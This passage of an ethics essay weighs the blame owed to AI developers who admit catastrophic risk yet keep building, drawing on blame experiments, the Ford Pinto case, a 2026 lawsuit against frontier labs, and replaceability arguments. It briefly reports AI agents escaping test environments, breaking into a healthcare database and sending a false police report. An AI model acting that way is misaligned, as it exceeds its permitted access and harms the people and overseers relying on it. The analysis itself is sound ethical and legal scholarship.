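How much a company gives up by delaying is evidence of how much its leaders care, which matters to anyone who judges blame by the quality of their will. Whether they are justified in going on depends partly on how much the delay reduces the danger. If both Amodei and Lifland are right, Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying for six weeks but made the rest of us only slightly safer, so the delay is better evidence of good motives than of a justification for going on. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of good motives, since a company whose models have just broken into other people's computers has plenty of selfish reasons to pause.

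It also matters who can tell when a promise applies. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Only Anthropic can know what it believes, and a company with $81 billion of new money has strong reasons to keep believing that it can succeed. If Lab A instead promised to halt all testing after any escape until an outside inspector had approved the repairs, the hospitals could check whether it had kept its promise.

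## How people and courts judge those who admit a danger and go on

A developer who admits a danger deserves less blame than one who knows of it and keeps quiet, but juries, customers and voters may not agree.

### The chairman who did not care

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the program, and it harms the environment. In the other version, which half the people read, the program helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little.

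Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Knobe noted in a later reply to critics that only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. On a scale from 0 to 6, readers gave the chairman an average of 4.8 for blame in the harm story and 1.4 for praise in the benefit story. A similar pair of stories, about a lieutenant who moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire, produced much the same pattern.

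The chairman is a bit like a candid AI builder, since he hears about a danger, acknowledges it and goes ahead. But he is practically certain of the harm, which the Model Penal Code counts as acting knowingly, while a builder who sees a 10% chance of disaster is at most reckless. He also says he doesn't care, whereas most AI executives who talk about danger say they are worried.

Later experiments gave the decision-maker a different attitude from the chairman's. In *The Folk Strike Back* (2008), Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian described a city planner who feels terrible that his clean-up program will put people out of work but goes ahead with it. Most readers did not think he increased unemployment intentionally. In the six studies of *Can Unintended Side Effects Be Intentional?* (2010), Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle found that people were more likely to call a harm intentional the more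 the person in the story seemed to want it. When people could choose between several descriptions of what the chairman did, few picked "intentionally", and they preferred to say that he harmed the environment *knowingly*.

So an executive who expresses regret about a danger will probably be judged more kindly than one who seems indifferent to it. This fits the view that blame depends on the quality of a person's will. But readers of these stories know what the planner feels because the experimenters tell them. The public has only an executive's word for his feelings, and he can easily express regret he doesn't feel.

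The answers also don't settle what the chairman deserves. Knobe did not treat ordinary usage as the final authority. Two critics, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, suspected that people call the harm intentional because "he didn't do it intentionally" sounds like letting him off. If they are right, people were using their answers to express blame they had already decided on. Widespread blame can be wrong, as it was in the many societies that thought it fair to punish a whole family for one member's crime.

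### Hypocrites who own up

A builder who calls the race to superintelligence reckless while taking part in it may be accused of hypocrisy. Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argued that people dislike hypocrites because their condemnation of a wrong falsely suggests that they don't do it themselves. In the first experiment, 619 people read stories about misconduct such as cheating on a take-home exam. Readers thought a character who condemned the misconduct was less likely to commit it. In a second experiment, a character who condemned the misconduct convinced readers of his innocence more than one who said directly that he didn't do it. When the character turned out to do it, readers thought worse of the hypocrite than of someone who had lied about his own behaviour.

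The researchers then tested "honest hypocrites", who condemn something and admit that they sometimes do it anyway. Readers didn't hold the contradiction against them, but admitting to a different failing did not help.

For AI companies, this suggests that admitting what they do removes the extra dislike people feel for hypocrites, but not their disapproval of the conduct itself. People will probably judge a lab that says "this race is dangerous, and we are in it too" less harshly than one that scolds its rivals and hides its own shortcuts. A lab shouldn't expect credit for admitting that its chatbot invents quotations if it hid an unsealed test network. The experiments used everyday misdeeds, though, and didn't ask participants to forgive a danger to themselves. People may forgive someone who admits to wasting electricity more easily than someone who admits to risking their lives.

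### When disclosure makes behaviour worse

An admission may also change how the person who makes it behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had 147 students play a game in which "estimators" guessed the value of jars of coins that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. "Advisers", who got a closer look, sent them suggestions. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimators' accuracy too, but gave others a conflict of interest by paying them more when the estimators guessed high.

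| Advisers' pay | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| Rewards high guesses, and estimators don't know | about $20 | about $17 |
| Rewards high guesses, and estimators know | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing the conflict led the advisers to exaggerate by another $4. Estimators became more sceptical and took about $6 off the advice instead of $3, but their guesses still ended up higher than they would have been without disclosure. Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead people who had been warned.

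The second explanation is the worrying one for AI, because a company that has told the world its product might be catastrophic could come to feel it has done its duty and take less care. The coin game can't show that any company has done so. The advisers in the game disclosed a financial interest, not a physical danger, and they couldn't remove the conflict because the experimenters had set their pay.

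In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Lab A could similarly have avoided its open connection. A rule requiring labs to publish whether they had sealed the test network would give them a reason to seal it. A general announcement that AI might end the world gives them no such reason, because no single fix would make the announcement unnecessary.

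### How people divide blame between a worker and an AI

After an AI-related disaster, people must also decide whom to blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people assign blame for mistakes at a bank. In the first, 302 people imagined that they and a teammate had processed loan applications and that the team had discriminated against some applicants. The teammate was a person for some participants and an AI system for others. The story didn't indicate which of the two had caused the mistake.

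People assigned themselves more responsibility when they had worked with an AI. In the other experiments, the mistake varied and some participants judged a loan officer instead of themselves. Scores for the human team member are out of 100.

| Experiment | People | Whom they judged | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 in both versions | Someone else | 65.6 | 51.4 |
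| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |

Nyilasy and colleagues traced the difference to autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to choose, so they assigned responsibility to the person who could have questioned or overruled it. Beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not explain the result.

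The gaps range from 7 to 14 points and all run in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the researchers didn't preregister the studies (publish their plan of analysis in advance) and every scenario concerned bank loans. For AI developers, the bigger limitation is that participants chose between two teammates and weren't asked how much blame the AI's maker deserved. The finding does suggest that people may direct some of their anger over a failure at the employee who worked with the system, even when the people who sold it knew far more about its faults. The effect might also shrink as agents become more independent, because an AI that breaks out of its test environment doesn't much resemble a junior colleague following orders.

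Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, start from the opposite observation, that people often blame the technology. They think an AI system can't really be responsible, but that blaming it can still help investigators find out which people failed. One of their examples is a class action filed in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew an algorithm it used to deny care was wrong 90% of the time, and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. The plaintiffs' case depends on what people at the company knew and what they did next, and courts have long judged such questions.

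### What the Pinto case punished

Courts hear evidence from both sides and give reasons that a higher court can check, so their decisions are more considered than answers to a questionnaire. They also reflect lobbying, procedure and who could afford a lawyer. The best-known American case about a company that knew of a danger and carried on is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, which a California appeal court decided in 1981.

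In 1972 Lily Gray's new Ford Pinto stalled on a motorway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames, killing Gray and severely burning her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, who survived. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture in rear-end collisions at fairly low speed. One set of improvements, costing $15.30 a car, would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Witnesses testified that senior managers knew about the problem and went ahead to save money.

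The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. On appeal, Ford argued that California law allowed punitive damages only for "malice", and that malice meant wanting to hurt someone. The court disagreed, holding that a manufacturer acts with malice if it goes ahead in conscious disregard of the probability that its conduct will injure people. It relied on a 1979 decision about a drunk driver, who had no wish to hurt anyone either. This standard is close to recklessness, which the Model Penal Code defines in terms of a substantial risk rather than a probability.

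California has since made punitive damages harder to win. A plaintiff must now show by clear and convincing evidence that the conduct was "despicable" as well as consciously dangerous, and that an officer, director or managing agent of the company was involved. Lab A would therefore not owe punitive damages because of an engineer's private worries alone, but it might well owe them if its chief technology officer sent a message acknowledging that the network might be open and telling the team to start anyway.

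In *Grimshaw*, Ford never told the public what its tests had shown, so it belongs with the builders who knew of a danger and kept silent rather than with those who admitted it.

Most people remember a different part of the story, a Ford memo that compared the cost of a safety improvement with the dollar value of the lives it would save. Gary Schwartz (1991), in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, pointed out that the memo was about rollovers, not rear-end collisions, covered American cars in general, and went to a federal regulator that itself put a dollar value on lives. The memo's reputation suggests that people can be more offended when someone weighs a danger in writing than when someone ignores it.

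W. Kip Viscusi tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They read about car makers that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to set higher punitive damages if the company had first compared costs and benefits, even though a company that skipped this analysis had shown less concern for its customers. Valuing lives more highly in the analysis did not protect a company and even seemed to raise the award. Real jurors, however, hear much more evidence and argue with one another before deciding.

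### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They accuse the companies of *knowingly* creating technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026).

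Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
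- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the health or comfort of a whole community. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing, and to ban AI systems from running research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

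Unlike in *Grimshaw*, the plaintiffs here are asking the court to prevent future harm, not to punish the companies for what they knew. The Unfair Competition Law gives private plaintiffs no damages, punitive or otherwise. They must still show that they lost money or property themselves, and Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

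Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* presents the executives' warnings near the start. Besides Altman's remark about the end of the world and Amodei's 25% figure, the plaintiffs quote Elon Musk, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The only remark they include from Mark Zuckerberg is milder and concerns keeping control of superintelligence. The plaintiffs then say they agree with the warnings, writing that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

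If the companies tell the judge that the danger is remote, the plaintiffs can quote the companies' own statements against them. But Amodei's figure, like Hubinger's, covers AI as a whole, not just his own company, and a chief executive's prediction is weak evidence of what will happen. The hacking incidents in the complaint are better evidence for the fourth and fifth practices. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

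Two days before the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs sued, Anthropic filed an amended share prospectus, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to investors. The plaintiffs cite a passage about a catastrophic AI incident so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the loss. This may be the most useful admission for their case, because courts usually prefer to let a defendant act and pay for any damage afterwards, and reserve injunctions for harm that money can't put right. A company that has said the damage might be too large to insure will find it harder to oppose an injunction.

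Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is strong but the case for this particular order is much weaker. He objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them. Nobody can predict everything about aircraft or medicines either, and regulators allow both because engineers and doctors can manage the risks. The comparison helps the companies only if they can show that they manage their risks in the same way, and an agent that escapes its test environment is evidence that they can't yet.

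Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Whether using admissions as evidence discourages honesty

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this suit that their chief executives should give fewer interviews, but other lawsuits make that lesson less clear. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for too little candour, alleging among other things that it misrepresented how safe ChatGPT is, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, users in Florida and California accused four AI companies of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*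 reports. A company can therefore be sued both for carrying on despite a danger and for agreeing with its rivals to address it.

Staying silent about a danger also carries legal risk. Manufacturers generally have a duty to warn customers about dangers they know of, and investors can sue a company whose prospectus omits a serious risk. Anthropic couldn't safely have left catastrophe out of its prospectus to keep activists from quoting it. The pressure to keep quiet is greatest in interviews, blog posts and internal emails, where the law doesn't require disclosure. Outsiders also learn what executives really think from these sources.

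Some evidence from medicine suggests that admitting mistakes need not lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.8. The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state. The hospitals also offered to pay for harm they caused, which AI companies mostly don't do when they warn the public.

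Courts could protect candour by keeping public warnings as evidence but limiting what they can prove. A warning can show that a company believed in a danger, but plaintiffs should need independent evidence, such as test results, incidents or expert testimony, to show that the danger was real and that the company had no adequate justification for creating it. This would be better than banning plaintiffs from quoting warnings at all, because a builder could then make its knowledge of a danger unusable in court by putting it in a blog post. The advisers in the coin game also show how people may act once a warning has made them feel covered.

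The rule would also have to remove the advantage of silence. Suppose the right penalty for knowingly running a certain risk is $100 million. Plaintiffs can prove what a candid lab knew nine times out of ten, but what a silent lab knew only three times out of ten. The candid lab's expected penalty is $90 million and the silent lab's is $30 million, so keeping quiet saves $60 million. If a court charged the silent lab $300 million whenever its concealment was proved, its expected penalty would also be $90 million. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell defended this kind of calculation in *Punitive Damages* (1998), in which the court raises damages to make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. The larger penalty is also fairer than it looks, because the silent lab deceived people as well as endangering them.

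A lab could still avoid both penalties by making sure it never learned of any danger. To prevent this, courts should judge it by what a reasonable developer would have tested for, as negligence law already does. They should also not count a careful risk analysis against the company that wrote it, regardless of what Viscusi's respondents would have done. A company deserves punishment if it goes ahead when its analysis shows it should stop, or if it rigs the analysis to avoid that conclusion.

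American aviation offers a model for handling near misses. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and if they report promptly, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Under a similar scheme, Lab B could have told an AI regulator about its open connection without fear of a fine, and the regulator could have told Lab A to check for the same fault before the hospitals lost their records. Lab A could not have used the scheme after the outage to escape the families' claims.

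## The defence that someone else would build it anyway

After the outage, a reporter asks Lab A's chief executive why he trained a hacking agent when he knew that it might escape. He answers that Lab B was training one too, so stopping would have made no difference. This is the replaceability defence. Some builders make a stronger version of it, claiming that their work makes things better because the alternative builder is worse. According to Fortune, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that staff there were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

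### An excuse and a justification

Someone who says only that his act makes no difference has given no reason for doing it. If the victims will die whatever he does, refusing would not hurt them, so the claim can't show that taking part was right. At most, he can offer the excuse that he had no control over the outcome, but this excuse is weak because he did control his own part. Jones, in Frankfurt's example, couldn't have changed the outcome either, and he still seems responsible.

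Someone who says his act makes things better is offering a justification. If he is right, the people in danger are safer because he took part, and he has nothing to excuse.

The two claims need different evidence. For the first, Lab A would have to show that another lab would have created the same danger at about the same time. If the other lab had needed another year, the hospitals would have had that time to improve their defences. For the second, Lab A would have to show that it was more careful than whoever would have taken its place, and that its presence didn't make its rivals less careful. It can't show this, since it skipped the same check as Lab B, and Lab C was more careful than either.

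Lab A's excuse that "someone else would do it" is also flawed because Lab B ran its own test in addition to Lab A's, not in its place. If each test had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing patients, the two together had a chance of about two in a hundred, and Lab A could have cut that to one in a hundred by stopping. The defence works better for superintelligence, if the first lab to build it determines what happens to everyone else.

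### The scientist in the weapons laboratory

*It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that the same argument could defend almost any wrong, because someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer, and few of us would accept it from them. He still finds it hard to answer, especially for people who, like him, judge acts mainly by their consequences.

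A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought that this question doesn't help, because the scientist's act, fully described, is "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take". If everyone in that position did so, there would be no more weapons research than before.

Glover thought it more promising to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can look for useful research instead, which a less scrupulous candidate might not bother to do. His refusal may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, an effect that a candidate who merely fails to get the job will not have. Some scientists might plan to take the job and work as slowly as they can without being sacked. Glover warned that this would mean years of constant deceit, a habit people find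 hard to keep out of the rest of their lives.

He also described *spirals*, in which small effects feed on themselves. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. An AI race can work the same way, since each lab that joins makes the others hurry and gives other companies a reason to join. So a lab that says the race was happening anyway may be part of the reason it is happening so fast.

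Side effects don't always count against taking part. Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work. Nobody would notice if he refused the job, and Glover accepted that he might be right to take it. He thought an act that truly made no difference of any kind would not be wrong. He suspected that people who refuse regardless of the results care too much about their own moral purity, although he thought we could admire their character without agreeing with their decision.

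Few builders could use even Glover's version of the defence, because a company with thousands of staff and the attention of governments is very different from an obscure scientist.

### George and the keener rival

The best-known example of the second version is in Bernard Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who will push the research along faster.

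Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should accept the job. If only outcomes matter, we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do, so if George refused, he would be responsible for the extra progress his rival made. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what *we* do. He didn't think George could treat his opposition to these weapons as just one more item to weigh, because it is part of who he is.

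This objection loses some of its force as the stakes rise. If George could save a city by taking the job, its inhabitants might reasonably ask why his commitments mattered more than their lives. But we should also be suspicious of George's situation, because everything he knows about the rival comes from a man who is trying to fill the vacancy. Williams admitted that examples like his exclude alternatives arbitrarily, and a real George could look for other work or tell a newspaper about the laboratory. An AI company that tells recruits that worse people will build the technology without them is, like the older chemist, trying to fill a job.

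Later in the book, Williams described how the reasoning can go wrong even when every step is correct. Suppose someone always does the least bad thing needed to prevent a worse outcome, and his opponent knows this. The opponent raises the stakes, he responds, and the opponent raises them again. Both can see that this will end in disaster, but his own principles never let him stop. Williams thought that people need a firm disposition to do less than the situation seems to demand, even if they sometimes lose a lot by it. For a lab, that might mean never testing a hacking agent behind a barrier that nobody has checked, whatever its rivals are doing.

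### True of each lab, false of all of them

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave a version of the two-assassins case in which X and Y both shoot him and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did. If we looked only at each act's own effects, we would conclude that neither did wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a *set* of acts that together harm someone.

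Parfit limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here is X and Y. Without that limit, the set could also include Fred Astaire, who did nothing wrong, because Parfit would have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

Another of his cases shows when the second version of the defence succeeds. X tricks Parfit into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y then saves a third person's life in the only way he can, which kills Parfit at once and without pain. X alone could have prevented Parfit's death, so X is the whole group, and Y is justified because he saved someone and left Parfit no worse off.

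Three labs that each release a system capable of causing a disaster are like the gunmen, who each had a degree of responsibility of one third in the earlier calculation. Each lab can truthfully say that the disaster would have happened without it, but the disaster wouldn't have happened if none of them had released a system.

Every lab can also be right that its own work makes things better, even though the labs together make things worse. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is zero if neither of two labs works on it, 8% if only one does, and 6% if both do, because each finds faults in the other's methods. Each lab can correctly say that it lowers the risk from 8% to 6% by staying, but together they have raised it from zero to 6%.

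In that case, the labs have a good reason to stop together, though neither has a good reason to stop alone. Parfit held that someone who does the best act available to him may still fail to do what he ought if he could have persuaded his group to do something better. So a lab that relies on this defence must make a serious offer to stop if the others do. A lab that lobbies against rules that would bind all of them has a much weaker claim to the defence, since it is helping to keep its rivals in the race.

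### Where a safer lab breaks even

Suppose several labs are racing to build superintelligence, the first to succeed decides the outcome, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whichever lab wins. A more careful lab is thinking of joining. The risk would be only 10% if it won, and it would have a one-in-three chance of winning. But its entry would make every lab hurry, including itself, which would raise the risk from each by *s* percentage points.

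If the new lab stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins, the risk is

1/3 × (10 + *s*) + 2/3 × (20 + *s*) = 16.7 + *s*.

The lab breaks even when *s* is about 3.3 points. In general, the break-even point is the lab's chance of coming first multiplied by the difference between its risk and its rivals'. Assuming each year of lost preparation adds two points, the new lab lowers the total risk only if it brings superintelligence forward by less than twenty months.

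The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even rise in risk | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 points | 20 months |
| The lab's own risk is really 16%, not 10% | 1.3 points | 8 months |
| Rivals copy its safety methods, which cuts their risk by 3 points | 5.3 points | 32 months |
| Its staff could have cut the risk to 19% by working elsewhere | 2.3 points | 14 months |

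These numbers are invented, and a real lab would have to estimate them. A founder who wants to build will tend to overrate his own lab's care and underrate how much he speeds up other labs. The last row is the easiest to forget, but the right comparison is with the best thing the lab's founders and staff could have done instead, which might have been to work for regulation or do safety research at a university.

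A lab that only just passes the break-even point also has a poor justification, given how uncertain the estimates are. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose a serious risk on others for a benefit only 1.1 times the harm, though ten times might be enough. Under the tenfold standard, the new lab in the example could speed up the race by at most two months.

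Saunders also wants racers to write down in advance what would make them stop, to check whether their rivals are really close, and to try negotiation even if it will probably fail, since trying takes few resources compared with racing. Outsiders can check whether a lab has met these conditions. A lab that has never looked for evidence about its rivals has a weak case that it needs to beat them.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

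An employee can ask the same questions about a single job. Joe Carlsmith (2025) did so in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, much of it studying the risk of an AI takeover. On 3 November 2025 he announced he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude.

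Carlsmith gives a double-digit percentage chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk. The only justifications he finds viable appeal to the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence instead, and he notes that people can make this appeal badly, for example by saying that it will happen anyway and they want to be part of the action.

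He gives three main reasons for going:

- He thinks the work on Claude's character matters and suits his skills, and he expects to learn how AI development works from the inside.
- He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading lab can share evidence of danger, set good examples and support regulation. He is less sure of this than he would like to be.
- Even if the company does more harm than good, he thinks a person can rightly work there if their own work does more good than harm.

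The third reason is the most important, because it separates Carlsmith's own justification from the company's. He accepts that an employee will usually strengthen whatever the employer is doing, so anyone who claims an exception has to argue for it. Work on how an AI system should treat people is a better candidate for an exception than work that makes the system more powerful. But a better-behaved Claude also sells better, and some of that money pays for the next model.

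He also considers whether Anthropic should stop by itself, following a rule that every lab would do well to follow. He thinks not, because some competitors seem ready to continue whatever the others do. But he thinks Anthropic should perhaps drop out at some point, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. This is a reasonable answer about stopping alone, but it doesn't remove the duty to seek a joint halt, which he supports.

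One reader of the post said that Carlsmith had fully justified *not* working at Anthropic and then concluded the opposite. The reader also complained that he had ignored an obvious alternative, campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss whether people should concentrate on restraining AI development from outside. He answers that the world also needs progress on safety, and that labs can support restraint too. But he says he won't explain how he compared his own options, so readers can't check the step his decision most depends on.

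In one of Parfit's examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. If I leave to save ten other people by myself, a fifth person will take my place on the platform, so I should go and save the ten. Replaceability therefore reduces the good that someone can claim to do, as well as the harm. If Anthropic could easily have hired another thoughtful philosopher, Carlsmith would achieve less there than it seems. He concedes that the company may already be absorbing too many of the people who worry about AI safety, but replies that this particular work suits him especially well.

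The objection about money is harder to answer. Employees at AI companies often receive shares or rights to shares, so they gain if the company grows and lose if it stops. Someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger and says he will arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave and to see the shares lose their value. He decided to accept the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and to reconsider later.

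A person who can afford a loss may still want to avoid it, and people can't reliably tell whether money is affecting their judgement. Refusing the shares would have removed one bias, but not the influence of a salary or of colleagues who all believe in the company. It would be better to pay staff who make safety decisions in cash worth the same as the shares. That is mainly up to the employer, so Carlsmith deserves only part of the blame for the conflict of interest. He also deserves some credit for telling readers how little his joining should reassure them.

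### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he thought the Allies needed an atomic bomb to deter Hitler from using one, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him. This was the better form of the replaceability defence, with Nazi Germany as the alternative builder.

Late that year, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found evidence in Strasbourg that the Germans had no large bomb project. According to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat heard this from the physicist James Chadwick and decided to leave the Manhattan Project as a result. After Rotblat's death, John Holdren wrote in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

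The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him as saying that he had doubted for some time whether his presence was justified. He stayed because the Germans might still have found a shortcut to the bomb. They had given up long before, so his justification had disappeared while he was still working. Blaming him for that would be harsh, since he had no way to gather intelligence himself and left once he knew. The people who ran the Manhattan Project were better placed to find out sooner.

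Most of his colleagues stayed. Many had worked on the bomb for so long that they wanted to see whether it would work, and some hoped it would shorten the brutal war with Japan. Unlike curiosity, the hope of shortening the war was at least a new justification, which they could test against the facts. Others stayed and objected. Leo Szilard, who with Albert Einstein had first alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, organised a petition asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using it. The petition never reached Truman, Saunders notes, and the project's director responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

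Rotblat's departure made no difference to the bomb either. He was still right to go, because his reason for helping to build it no longer held. He also suffered for leaving. Security officials accused him of spying, and his belongings vanished on the train home, according to the Pugwash history blog's *Rotblat* (2009). The officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he wanted to be nearer his family.

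That threat removed one of the benefits Glover expected from refusing on principle, that other scientists would hear about the refusal and think again. Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for his work against nuclear weapons, but in 1944 the other scientists at Los Alamos couldn't follow his example because they didn't know about it.

### Rank, role and the cost of leaving

Senior people are generally the least entitled to say that they make no difference, because rank usually brings both knowledge and control. Lab A's chief executive could have postponed the test with one message. He might say that the board would have replaced him with someone worse, but his dismissal for refusing to run a dangerous test would have been front-page news, which would have made the test harder for his successor to run.

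For junior staff, the claim is closer to the truth. Suppose a thousand engineers together bring superintelligence forward by the twenty months in the example. Each accounts for about fifteen hours, which nobody would notice. Glover answered this with a story about a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunches. At first, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Later, out of guilt, each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit had still done a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one lunch. An engineer's fifteen hours also count, because they affect everyone on Earth. How much the engineer is to blame depends on what they knew and why they took the job.

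An employee's role can matter more than their rank. An engineer who trains the agent to break into networks creates the danger directly, unlike the lab's cook. The replaceability defence is especially weak for people whose job is to stop dangerous work. If Lab A's test leader says he started the test because his replacement would have started it anyway, he is admitting that nobody at the lab, himself included, was doing his job of stopping dangerous tests.

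Staying can be better than leaving for someone who uses the position to improve things. While at OpenAI, Saunders and several colleagues argued that the company should not release systems it rated as high or critical risk without first reducing the risk, and the company committed to this. He resigned later, when he no longer trusted its leaders. An employee who says they are staying to improve things should be able to name something they have improved, or at least tried to, and something that would make them leave.

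The hardship of leaving a job can excuse someone for staying, but only if the hardship is serious. George had small children and no other offer. A young engineer whose right to live in the country depends on the job is in a similar position. A well-known researcher who could start elsewhere next month is not, even if she would give up shares worth millions, because losing the chance to become rich is not a hardship. The excuse also gets weaker as the danger grows. Fear of losing a salary might partly excuse someone for keeping quiet about a sloppy checklist, but hardly for starting a test that they expect to kill people.

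Employers can make it harder for staff to leave or to speak afterwards. Saunders says OpenAI used to threaten to take back equity that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company, and kept the agreements secret from current employees. It took steps to undo this after the story came out. According to Carlsmith, Anthropic also used to have secret agreements that barred former staff from criticising it, but has since dropped them. An employee who stays silent under such an agreement has a partial excuse, and the managers who wrote it are to blame for both the silence and whatever it hid.

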